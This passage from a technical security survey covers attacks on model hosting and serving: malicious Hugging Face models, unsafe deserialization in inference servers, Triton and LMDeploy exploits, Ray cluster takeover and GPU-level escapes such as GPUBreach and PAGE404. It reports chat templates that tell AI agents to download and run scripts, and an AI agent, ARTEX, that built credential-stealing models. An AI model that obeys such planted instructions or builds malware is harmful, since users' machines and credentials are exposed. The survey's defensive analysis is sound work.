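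According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, the program could then steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, and it mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. The templates in the other three repositories, which had no such program, contained instructions for AI agents with command-line access to download and run a script.

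The campaign JFrog reported took place two days before the Malspark scan. JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built the malicious models. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day. Only two held models that stole credentials. Nine were tests of a loader, and the other two were apparently for storing stolen data. The first credential-stealing model ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after upload and published the agent's access key and database password. Loading either model ran the hostile code only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, although the first also had malicious pickle files as a second route. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

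Some repositories spread malware without using a model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that copied an OpenAI release and included a script for downloading a password stealer. The repository had more than 200,000 recorded downloads, but the attack required a Windows user to run the script or a file that launched it. The Hacker News connects the case to a server that attackers had used to spread a remote-access program through npm, a site for sharing JavaScript packages.

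TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports a much larger number. JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are web pages for hosting demonstrations, that directed visitors to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox. The attackers also created 201 model repositories, some of them empty.

### Why the rates differ

Dividing the counts by the number of items examined gives very different rates. The table includes an earlier scan by Zhao and colleagues, which Ali and Case cite, and the scanning that Ali and Case continued until 19 August 2026.

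| Scan | Items examined | Judged malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, main scan | 145,000 models on three sites | 41 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Ali and Case, Hugging Face part of that scan | 105,000 models | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, later scan | 224,164 models on Hugging Face | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Zhao and colleagues | More than 705,000 models | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
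| Malspark | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 | 1 in 650,000 |

Malspark's lower rate does not show that Hugging Face became 300 times safer between August and November. Its five cases involved hidden programs or hostile chat templates in GGUF files, and none was a pickle that runs code on loading. As of September, 29 of Ali and Case's 41 models were still on the site. Malspark counted none of them in November, though Hugging Face is unlikely to have removed them all by then. Dividing Malspark's five cases by the 226,310 GGUF repositories alone gives a rate of about 1 in 45,000.

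Conversely, a tool that only watches system calls while a model loads would probably have missed all five, because loading them is harmless. The damage begins when a person or an agent acts on the model's output. Hodgkinson points out in *Trust at Inference Time* that an attacker can change a model's behaviour through its template without touching the weights.

The scans also use different definitions of "malicious". Digregorio and colleagues define a malicious action as an unexpected one whose goal is to harm the system. Ali and Case require harmful behaviour that they can observe when they run the model, whatever the uploader intended. In a subset of 10,000 models, other scanners and a manual check identified eight as malicious, of which Ali and Case's tool had caught five. One that it missed read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. The count of 41 is therefore probably too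 low under a broader definition. Ali and Case classed only 2 of the 145,000 in their main scan, or about 1 in 73,000, as real-world malware.

The age of the sample matters because sites remove malicious models. Ali and Case examined recent models, some within hours of upload, whereas Malspark examined what was online on one day. Malspark's scan came too late to include the repositories JFrog reported and too early to include most of the Roblox pages, which appeared on 29 and 30 November.

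The rate of malicious models also differs between sites. Ali and Case found none on ModelScope or Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, they should have found about 12 on ModelScope and 4 on Kaggle, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. One plausible reason is that people who test ways around scanners upload their attempts to Hugging Face, where those scanners run.

None of these rates gives the chance that a user will encounter a malicious model, because people don't choose models at random. Download counts are a closer measure of exposure but still unreliable. The five repositories Malspark reported had 2,428 downloads at the time of the report and 2,807 at a later check. Faisal points out that these figures count downloads, not people, and a downloader was safe from the hidden Windows program unless they ran the command.

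## What do model servers expose to other processes and machines?

A large model often runs as a group of processes, sometimes on several machines. These processes pass each other inputs, intermediate results and instructions over internal connections that users never see. An attacker who can write to one of these connections may be able to run code in the process at the other end.

### Why one model needs several processes

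The largest models don't fit in the memory of one GPU. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual solution, in which each machine runs some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate outputs to the next machine. Another method, tensor parallelism, splits the matrices within each layer, so the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer. Some servers also use separate processes for reading the prompt and writing the answer. The first process then has to send the second its KV cache, the intermediate results it stored while reading the prompt.

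Even a small model on one machine may need two processes, one to handle web requests and one to control the GPU. In the forum thread *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a user started vLLM with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and found 15 listening sockets. Thirteen had a loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The other two, the public port and one with no obvious purpose, accepted connections on every network interface. The address a server passes to `bind` determines which interfaces it listens on, and 0.0.0.0 means all of them.

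The unexplained socket was probably a TCPStore, which PyTorch's processes use to find each other. According to vLLM's *Security*, PyTorch creates a TCPStore that listens on all network interfaces by default, and this can happen even when vLLM runs on a single machine.

Serving processes communicate in four main ways:

- **Listening sockets** carry streams of bytes.
- **Message queues**, such as the library ZeroMQ, use sockets but deliver whole messages, sometimes to many receivers at once.
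- **Shared memory** lets processes on one machine open the same named region with `openat` and map it with `mmap`. They can then exchange data without further system calls, so a monitor that watches calls can't see what passes between them.
- **Remote procedure calls** let one process ask another to run a function and return the result. Ray, a framework for running Python across many machines, uses them for most of its internal traffic.

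### Python objects received over a socket

The `recv_pyobj` function in ZeroMQ's Python library receives a message and unpickles it. As with a pickle file, whoever wrote the message can choose which functions the receiver calls. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces this pattern through several model servers whose developers had copied code from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular server, began with "Adapted from vLLM".

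The vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, affected deployments that used tensor parallelism to split a model across several machines. Each secondary machine connected to the primary and unpickled whatever it received. The developers had assumed that only a trustworthy primary would send data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), which reproduces their advisory, explains that an attacker who controlled the primary could therefore run code on all the secondary machines. An attacker elsewhere on the local network could try to impersonate the primary by redirecting its traffic.

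On the secondary machine, the attack begins with calls to `socket`, `connect` and `recvfrom`, which the server also makes in normal operation. If the pickle starts a program, `clone` and `execve` follow. A firewall that blocks incoming connections to the secondary doesn't stop the attack, because the secondary opened the connection.

vLLM's developers decided not to fix the flaw in the old engine, V0, because the change would be invasive and few people used it this way, according to their advisory. Oligo Security lists the flaw as fixed because vLLM had switched to a new engine, V1, that doesn't have it. V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version. Between those versions, anyone who turned V0 back on and ran it across several machines had only network security to protect them.

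The other projects made different changes, according to Oligo Security. The last column follows from how each change works.

| Project | Change | Does it stop a hostile message from a compromised worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | JSON instead of pickle | Yes, because JSON can't name functions to call |
| Modular Max (CVE-2025-60455) | msgpack, another data-only format | Yes, for the same reason |
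| TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | A check that the sender knows a secret key | Not if the worker holds the key |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | A new default engine | Yes in V1, no in V0 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Not reliably |
| Sarathi-Serve | None | No |

In 2026, Orca Security disclosed three more unsafe deserialization flaws in SGLang. Two of them, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, let an attacker run code without logging in if the operator had exposed SGLang's image-generation or split-serving features to the network.

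Following the instructions didn't always protect an operator. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* describes a vLLM component that moves the KV cache between machines. The `--kv-ip` option was supposed to restrict the connection to a private network address, but in vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, PyTorch's TCPStore listened on all interfaces even when this option was set.

### Shared memory under a name the client supplies

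NVIDIA's Triton server runs models from many frameworks through components called backends. Its Python backend consists of C++ code that handles requests and a separate process that runs the model. The two exchange data through a private shared memory region whose name includes a long random identifier.

Triton also offers shared memory to its clients. A client on the same machine can create a region and register its name with Triton, which then reads inputs from the region and writes outputs to it. This avoids sending large arrays over the network. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker on another machine, with no account on the server, could turn this feature against the backend:

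1. The attacker sent a very large request. The backend couldn't make its private region big enough, and the error message it returned contained the region's full name.
2. The attacker registered that name as if the region were their own. Triton didn't check whether it was.
3. The attacker sent ordinary requests that named the region as the place for inputs or outputs. Triton then read from the backend's private memory or wrote over it.

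Triton's developers had in effect relied on the region's name staying secret. Once the attacker had the name, Triton opened and mapped the region with its own permissions, which the kernel allowed because the region belonged to Triton's own backend. This made Triton another confused deputy, since it used its own authority for a client that had supplied only a name.

The private region held pointers and a queue of messages between the two processes, and Wiz concluded that an attacker could corrupt them to take over the server. Wiz withheld the details of how the takeover would work, so the evidence that an attacker could read and write the memory is stronger than the evidence for a complete takeover. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) records a related out-of-bounds write with a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and says only that the flaw "might lead to remote code execution".

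NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced the fixes on 4 August, less than three months after Wiz reported the flaws. Wiz names the repaired version, 25.07, but does not describe the code change. Removing the name from the error message would break this chain, but checking who owns a shared-memory region is a sounder defence. A random name is hard to guess from another machine, but a process in the same container can usually find it by listing `/dev/shm`. In September 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) recorded another Triton flaw, which let an attacker who found and accessed the backend's region corrupt memory and stop the service.

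### Fetching a file from an address the user supplies

Many servers for models that accept images let the user send a web address instead of an image, and the server then downloads the image from that address. A user can therefore make the server connect to an address that the user cannot reach directly, such as a database on the internal network. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

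LMDeploy, a model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a flaw in its image loader (CVE-2026-33626). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), the loader checked only that an image's address began with "http". By default, the server also listened on every network interface and required no key.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a honeypot, a decoy server that the company had set up to observe attackers. The attack began 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main advisory list, although LMDeploy's own page had carried the advisory for three days by then. The attacker made ten requests in eight minutes. Some tried to make the image loader fetch from the cloud metadata service and from the usual ports of the Redis and MySQL databases. The attacker used another to test whether the server could reach an outside address. The attacker also tried an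 administrative command that disconnects one LMDeploy engine from another, which would have interrupted service in a real cluster.

These requests use the same system calls as fetching a photograph and differ only in their destination. The advisory says that the attacker receives cloud credentials, but its demonstration shows only that LMDeploy contacted a test server on the same machine. The credentials may not reach the attacker, because the metadata service replies with text, which LMDeploy would try to open as an image. Sysdig found that errors could reveal whether a database port was open, so the evidence that an attacker can map the internal network is stronger than the evidence that one can steal credentials.

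LMDeploy 0.12.3 refuses internal addresses. The sample code in the advisory looks up the host's address and checks it before making the request. If the request then looks up the address again, an attacker who controls the host's name could supply a public address for the check and an internal one for the connection. This is the same time-of-check to time-of-use error described above for Diffusers.

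vLLM's developers had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6242, and took a different approach. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) says that version 0.11.0 lets operators list the domains from which vLLM may fetch media. The list is optional, so an operator who doesn't set one gets no protection from it. It also had a gap, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) describes. vLLM used one library to check the address and another to make the request, and the two interpreted backslashes differently. An attacker could write an address that named an approved domain to the first library and an internal machine to the second. Version 0.14.1 closed the gap.

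An operator can also restrict connections outside the server, but has to know which ones the server needs. Sysdig advises that a model server's connections to loopback and private addresses "should be zero in normal operation". That can't be true of a server like the one in the forum thread, which had 13 loopback sockets for its own use, or of any model spread over a private network. According to the vLLM advisory, software that manages a cluster can't easily tell the server's own requests from those a user caused.

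Blocking the metadata service is easier, at least for servers that don't need its credentials. Amazon's newer version of the service requires a program to get a token with a PUT request before reading anything. LMDeploy's image loader could send only GET requests, so Sysdig considers requiring the newer version the most worthwhile protection against this kind of flaw.

### Why the documentation calls internal channels insecure

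vLLM's security page describes all communication between its machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network. It summarizes PyTorch's reasons. PyTorch's distributed features are for internal use only, they have no authorization "for performance reasons", and they send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs could slow each exchange, which is a serious concern because they exchange results at every layer for every token. Speed is a weaker reason to leave out authentication, because a process could verify the other side's identity once, when the connection opens, and keep the connection for hours.

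Ray is designed to run whatever Python code its users submit, so a stranger who submits a job is using it as intended. Ray's *Security* states that anyone who can reach its dashboard or job service can run code on the cluster, and that isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". For years, open-source Ray had no login for these services. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced one for version 2.52.0. However, VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* notes that operators must turn it on, although the vendor plans to make it the default.

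Authentication may also cover less than an operator expects. vLLM's `--api-key` option protects only paths that begin with `/v1`. Anyone who can reach the server can still query the model through `/invocations`, or stop it from answering through `/pause`, without the key. A developer mode adds `/collective_rpc`, which lets a caller run arbitrary methods on the engine. vLLM's developers recommend placing a reverse proxy in front of the server to forward only approved requests.

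*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that leaving isolation to operators predictably leads to exposure. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts only local connections by default. But its documented multi-user set-up makes it listen on every network interface, and it has no built-in login.

### How many services are reachable?

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to count 320,102 publicly reachable services from 15 frameworks in April 2025. These included 155,423 Ollama servers, 6,077 vLLM servers and 365 running Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models. They also found that many services allowed access without a login.

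The Ollama count probably far overstates how many servers were online at one time. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses for Ollama every day for a year. Their highest daily count was 16,821, about a ninth of FOFA's figure, and came five days after Hou and colleagues made theirs. Over the year they found 152,137 different addresses, 26.4% of which appeared on only one day. FOFA may keep entries for servers that have gone offline, which would produce such a gap, though a scan from one location can also miss some servers.

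Exposed servers rarely get updates. For five known flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running a version without the fix. By the end of the year, at most 2.9% had upgraded in place. The researchers caution against applying their results to vLLM and other servers, which people install and configure differently.

Most of these services are interfaces meant for users. There is less evidence about the internal channels. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet by searching for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection. But many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the company identified only some of the sockets as clearly belonging to model servers.

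*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand in early 2024. The figure comes from another search engine, Shodan, and includes honeypots. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or already compromised. Their count doesn't contradict the 365 found by Hou and colleagues, who searched for Ray Serve pages instead of Ray dashboards. But it may contain as many outdated entries as the Ollama count, so it doesn't show that 230,000 clusters were open to attack.

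### From one worker to the rest

Lumelsky and Elbaz describe attacks in which access to one machine quickly became access to a whole cluster. The attackers sent a job to an exposed Ray dashboard, which ran it without requiring a password. The job got a list of working machines from Ray, then used Ray's scheduler to start the attackers' program on each of them. The attackers did not need to exploit a memory error or steal a password, because Ray provides these functions to its users.

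The attackers used the clusters mainly to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid notice, they took only about 60% of the processors' capacity and hid their use of the GPUs, which Ray's dashboard showed as idle. They also opened reverse shells, one of which stayed open for 22 hours. When a job failed, the dashboard displayed the error message, which helped them fix the next attempt.

Blocking connections from outside the network would have prevented this attack, but it gives little protection once an attacker controls a machine inside. For example, an attacker might take over the primary machine of a four-machine vLLM deployment that still uses the V0 engine, perhaps through a bug in its request parser. The primary already has open connections to the other three machines, so the attacker can publish one malicious pickle that makes each of them run the attacker's code. The firewall doesn't block the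 pickle because the operator had to allow traffic over those connections.

The direction of the connection affects how far an attacker can get. In V0, the secondary machines only receive on this channel, so an attacker who controls one of them must impersonate the primary to reach the others. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) reports that the client and server in Ray 2.9.1 both used pickle to communicate. A compromised machine at either end could therefore attack the other. Ray doesn't isolate jobs that share a cluster, and its documentation tells operators to use a separate cluster for each workload that needs isolation.

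## Why is the GPU driver harder to restrict than files and sockets?

An operator can keep a private key out of a container and block connections to outside addresses without stopping the model inside from running, but a model that computes on a GPU needs the GPU's driver. Part of that driver runs in the kernel, so a defect there can give a process control of the whole machine. An operator can also learn little about a request from the system call that carries it to the driver, and most of the work reaches the GPU without any system call.

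### From the framework to the hardware

When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch calls CUDA, which passes the request to NVIDIA's driver. One part of the driver is a closed-source library inside the model process, which turns requests into commands for the hardware. The other part runs in the kernel and does whatever needs privileges, such as giving the process access to the GPU's memory. This simplified trace shows a process preparing to use a GPU, with names in place of the numeric command codes:

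```
1  openat("/dev/nvidiactl", O_RDWR) = 5
2  openat("/dev/nvidia0", O_RDWR) = 6
3  openat("/dev/nvidia-uvm", O_RDWR) = 7
4  ioctl(5, NV_ESC_RM_ALLOC, <pointer>) = 0
5  ioctl(5, NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, <pointer>) = 0
6  openat("/dev/nvidia0", O_RDWR) = 8
7  ioctl(5, NV_ESC_RM_MAP_MEMORY, <pointer>) = 0
8  mmap(NULL, 65536, PROT_READ|PROT_WRITE, MAP_SHARED, 8, 0)
       = 0x7f2100000000
```

gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for GPU support in that sandbox, explains most of these steps. Lines 1 to 3 open the device files for the driver as a whole, for the first GPU, and for unified memory, which the CPU and GPU can both use. Line 4 creates an object inside the driver, such as a block of GPU memory. The process later refers to the object by a number, much as it refers to an open file by its descriptor. Line 5 sends a control command, for instance to ask which GPUs are present.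 Lines 6 to 8 make a piece of the GPU's memory appear in the process's own memory. The process opens a fresh descriptor, attaches a description of the memory to it with `ioctl`, and then calls `mmap`.

After this preparation, the process submits work as described in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*:

1. The library writes its commands to a buffer in memory.
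2. It adds an 8-byte entry to a queue, giving the buffer's address and length.
3. It advances the queue's position counter and writes to the doorbell, a hardware register that tells the GPU to look for new work.
4. The GPU fetches the commands and runs them.
5. The GPU writes an agreed value to memory, where the process can read it and learn that the work is done.

None of these steps needs a system call. When the kernel maps the doorbell into the process's memory, it gives the process permission to write there. After that, an ordinary store instruction reaches the GPU directly. NVIDIA designed it this way because switching to the kernel for every submission would slow the program down.

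A system-call monitor can detect that a process set up a GPU, but not what the process computed on it. After setup, a language model and a cryptocurrency miner can look the same to the monitor, apart from occasional calls to get more memory or wait for a result. The monitor also misses data copied between main memory and the GPU, because the copy is itself a GPU command.

The researchers who traced this path recovered the hidden commands by modifying the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver, which is open source. They made the processor halt the program whenever it wrote to the doorbell, so they could read the new commands before it continued, because inspecting the memory at intervals would have missed some submissions. They built the tool to study performance. A defender could use the same method, but would have to stop the program at every submission and judge from the commands whether the arithmetic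 was harmful.

### A command number and a pointer

An `ioctl` call passes the kernel a descriptor, a command number and, usually, a pointer to a block of data. A seccomp filter can compare the numbers but can't follow the pointer to read the data, which holds most of the meaning of a call to NVIDIA's driver. In gVisor's record of a minimal CUDA program, the program used 14 commands of the main kernel module. One of them, `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, is "essentially another level of ioctls", because the driver reads a second command number from the data. The program used at least a dozen of these inner commands. A filter that lets the program query which GPUs are present must also allow every other inner command. A filter that allows `NV_ESC_RM_ALLOC` also can't control which kind of object the process creates.

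Even if the filter read the data, another thread could change it after the filter checked it and before the driver read it, which is the time-of-check to time-of-use error again.

Seccomp also can't read the path in an `openat` call or the address in a `connect` call, because both lie behind pointers. But operators can set file permissions, leave a file out of a container or write a firewall rule, and the kernel applies these controls after it has identified the file or address. Operators have no comparable general rule for NVIDIA commands, because only the driver defines what each command means.

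The driver has to interpret this input with kernel privileges. The data may contain pointers to further data, numbers that stand for driver objects, and file descriptors. Some commands include an address in the process's memory, and the driver must hold that memory in place so that the GPU can use it. If the driver miscalculates a size or releases the memory too early, the error happens inside the kernel. According to gVisor, NVIDIA was publishing driver flaws in fairly large batches every three to four months in 2023. The published details were not enough to show how many of those flaws would have been blocked by stricter checks on the data.

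Phones have the same weakness. Qualcomm's phone chips include a signal processor that apps can use to run neural networks, and software reaches its driver through `ioctl`. In October 2024, Qualcomm announced a fix for CVE-2024-43047, a flaw in how this driver tracked memory shared with the processor. The driver could keep using memory it had already released, which let an attacker corrupt the kernel. There were signs that attackers had already used the flaw against a limited number of targets. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites similar attacks on the drivers of two families of phone GPU, Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno, in which an app without special permissions could take over the kernel.

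### How gVisor filters GPU commands

gVisor can check the data that seccomp can't. The sentry, gVisor's replacement for the kernel, runs as an ordinary process and includes a component called nvproxy that handles NVIDIA commands. nvproxy copies the command's data, including anything the data points to, into the sentry's memory. It then replaces the program's pointers and descriptors with its own, sends the command to the real driver, and copies the result back.

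To do this, nvproxy needs the layout of each command's data, so it forwards only the commands that gVisor's developers have implemented. The resulting allowlist also covers inner commands and object types. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the developers built the list by running many GPU workloads and seeing which commands those workloads used. The sandbox exposes only the three kinds of device file in the trace above and leaves graphics and video functions off unless the operator turns them on.

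A seccomp filter around the sentry adds a second layer of protection, but it checks only the outer command numbers. An attacker who took over the sentry could therefore send the driver any inner command.

The allowlist takes a lot of work to maintain. NVIDIA may change the layout of a command's data in any release, so gVisor keeps separate definitions for each driver version it supports and requires an exact match. An operator who urgently needs a driver fix may have to wait until gVisor supports the fixed version.

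nvproxy has other limits, most of which gVisor states plainly. It forwards permitted commands almost unchanged, so a program in the sandbox can still exploit a driver bug that one of those commands reaches. It doesn't check the memory buffers that the GPU reads and writes directly. Its designers never intended it to isolate one GPU workload from another beyond what the driver and hardware already do. And once the program has mapped the doorbell, its submissions go straight to the GPU without passing through nvproxy, which is one reason the sandbox adds little delay to GPU work. gVisor still blocks many attacks on the rest of the kernel, but its developers tell users to keep NVIDIA's drivers up to date whether or not they use the sandbox.

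### Flaws in the software that gives containers a GPU

A container shares the host's kernel, so it also uses the kernel part of the host's GPU driver. The driver's libraries must match the version of the kernel part, so the right libraries and device files must be added to each container as it starts. For NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them, running with high privileges on the host. It has to work with the container's image, the package of files and settings from which the container starts, and a stranger may have made that image.

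Several of the toolkit's flaws came from relying on something the image could change. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-0132 was a gap between when the toolkit checked something and when it used it, which a crafted image could exploit to reach the host's file system. The flaw affected versions up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list a fix in version 1.17.0 for a related flaw, CVE-2024-0134, in which links created while a container started could lead outside it.

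NVIDIA removed a feature in version 1.17.4 of the toolkit to fix a later flaw, CVE-2025-23359. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) notes that the fix stopped the toolkit from mounting certain compatibility libraries from the container in the default library folder. These libraries let a program built for a newer version of CUDA run on an older driver. Version 1.17.5 restored the feature through a hook, a program that runs at a set point while a container starts.

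Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a vulnerability in that hook, CVE-2025-23266. The hook ran as root on the host but inherited environment variables from the container's image. One such variable can tell the dynamic linker to load an extra library into a program. An image could set that variable and supply a library, and the library's code would then run as root on the host. The attack needed no memory error, and the flaw was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The toolkit's design relied on the image's settings affecting only programs inside the container, but they also affected the hook, which ran outside it.

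Wiz lists every version up to 1.17.7 as affected, but says those before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in CDI mode, which was not the default. Restoring the compatibility feature therefore seems to have exposed the default mode to an older weakness. Some installations of 1.17.7 may not have been vulnerable, since kidbomb, in *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, reproduced the attack on that version only after changing a setting to make the hook run.

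Version 1.17.8 contains the fix, although NVIDIA describes the change only as adding a debugging variable to the hooks. kidbomb explains that this works because a hook with its own list of variables doesn't inherit the image's, even if the list has only one entry. The older kind of error, a gap between check and use, has since returned. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* reports one in versions up to 1.19.0 that an attacker might use to run code and gain privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixes it.

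Restricting the model's system calls would not have stopped an attack through CVE-2025-23266, because the hook is a separate program that runs before the model process starts. A scan of the model's weights would not have detected the attack either. The danger is greatest for a cloud company that runs its customers' images on shared machines. Wiz recommends that such companies add at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine.

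### GPUBreach: from a CUDA program to root

Even a driver that handles every command correctly depends on the GPU's memory to keep its data intact. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which reading one row of memory cells too often changes bits in a neighbouring row. GPUBreach, an attack by Lin and colleagues, uses this fault to let an ordinary CUDA program take control of the machine.

The attacker only needs to run CUDA code from an ordinary account, which hostile code in a GPU model process can usually do. The researchers carried out the attack on an RTX A6000 with error correction (ECC) turned off. This card is common in workstations and also available from cloud companies.

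The attack targets the GPU's page tables, which map each process's addresses to physical memory. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in their own memory, normally far from users' data. The researchers found that once the first area for tables is full, the driver places new ones among users' data, in blocks of 2 megabytes. Forcing a new block would ordinarily take about 256 gigabytes of memory, far more than the card has, but with unified memory it took about 1 gigabyte. The researchers could then place a table where they knew a bit would flip. The flipped bit gave their program control of its own page table, which let it read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

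They used this access to steal secret keys from another process running NVIDIA's cuPQC cryptography library, and to read the weights of a language model. They also cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero by altering a single branch in NVIDIA's matrix library code. The weights were untouched, so checking them would not have revealed the cause.

Finally, the attack gained root on the host, even with the IOMMU turned on. The IOMMU is hardware, present in many machines, that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. The GPU changed only data that it was allowed to write, but the kernel part of the driver used that data without checking it properly and overwrote other kernel memory, including the record of which user the process belonged to. The process became root without calling `setuid`, so a monitor watching for that call would have missed it.

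| Setting | Does it stop the published attack? |
|---|---|
| Error correction on | Yes |
| Unified memory off | Yes |
| IOMMU on | No |
| Multi-Process Service on (lets processes share a GPU) | No |
| Multi-Instance GPU on (divides a GPU into partitions) | Unknown |
| GPU confidential computing on | Unknown |

Turning on error correction is the more practical of the two settings that work. It slows the card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default on cards of this kind. It may not be a complete defence, because attacks that flip several bits at once have defeated error correction in ordinary computer memory, though the team did not demonstrate this on a GPU.

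Turning off unified memory can break programs. The gVisor project found in 2023 that PyTorch and TensorFlow hardly used the function that allocates unified memory, but CUDA programs still needed its device file, so an operator can't just remove the file. nvproxy exposes the same file, and the GPU's memory accesses don't pass through it, so nvproxy probably wouldn't stop the attack.

The team demonstrated the complete attack on only one model of card. It also tested the last stage, from GPU to host, on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but saw no bit flips on either and had to simulate them. That stage worked across a wide range of driver versions. The researchers propose that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, which would block the route to root even on a card with faulty memory. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might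 update its security notice on Rowhammer.

### PAGE404: leaks between partitions

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card into partitions with separate processing units and memory, so that a cloud company can rent each one to a different customer. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that information can still leak between partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. The attacker needs a partition and a container on the same machine as the victim, but no administrator privileges.

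The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory, and the driver moves heavily used regions into the GPU's faster memory. All the partitions share one set of counters and one kernel driver. A program that uses many regions pushes another customer's regions out of the counters and delays their move, and that customer can measure the delay.

Two cooperating programs in different partitions can use these delays to send each other messages, which a firewall can't block because they don't cross a network. The researchers reached about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, and 15,500 with about 5%. At the lower speed, the 2,602-byte private key from the earlier theft trace would take about two and a half seconds to send, while a 65-gigabyte model would take nearly two years.

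An attacker can also learn about a victim who isn't cooperating. Researchers told different language models apart with an accuracy of around 90% or more, and estimated the number of tokens a model had processed to within about 5 on average. They could also infer some activity by a customer who was using only the CPU, because the driver sometimes waits for the same kernel lock as that customer's memory calls. The attacks did not recover prompt text or the victim's model weights.

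NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue. It called the leak coarse and pointed out that untrusted customers don't share NVLink, its fast connection between processors. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. The coarseness of the leak limits spying more than covert messages, since a stolen key is small enough to send through a slow channel. MIG doesn't prevent the spying or the covert messages. Giving each customer a whole machine would prevent both, because customers would then share neither the counters nor the driver.

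### What partitioning and confidential computing protect

MIG gives each customer a fixed share of the card and keeps programs in one partition out of another's memory. But customers in containers still send commands to the same kernel driver, and a customer who exploits a bug in that driver could take over the host and every partition. With NVIDIA's vGPU technology, each customer instead gets a virtual machine with its own copy of the driver, although Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that vGPU isn't available on Arm-based machines such as the GH200.

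GPU confidential computing protects a customer from the company that owns the machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied it on NVIDIA's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. GPU confidential computing requires a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host's operating system and administrators can't read it. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys to protect the data that passes between them. The GPU can also produce a signed report to prove that it is genuine and in a trustworthy state. Existing applications run without changes.

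The data isn't encrypted while the GPU works on it, so the design relies on other barriers to keep the host out of the GPU's memory. It doesn't guarantee that the service will stay available, since whoever controls the host can shut the machine down, and it doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip to probe its connections. It also depends entirely on the virtual machine, which holds all the privileges needed to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues list a series of flaws that researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's versions of these virtual machines.

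Confidential computing gives little protection against a malicious model, because the model runs inside the protected virtual machine. Hostile code there can read whatever its account can read and can send commands to the driver as usual. A bug in the driver would give it control of the virtual machine's kernel, but it would need another flaw to reach the host. An ordinary virtual machine with its own GPU provides the same containment.

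## What changes when the model itself chooses the calls?

An AI agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model requests, so the system calls on the user's machine depend on what the model writes.

### From generated text to a system call

A language model produces only text. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor add a surrounding program, often called a harness, that tells the model which tools it can use and how to request them. To run a project's tests, the model might generate this:

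```
{"name": "Bash", "input": {"command": "pytest tests/test_login.py"}}
```

The harness recognizes the text as a request and starts a shell with the command. In simplified form, the kernel receives these calls:

```
1  clone(...) = 4711
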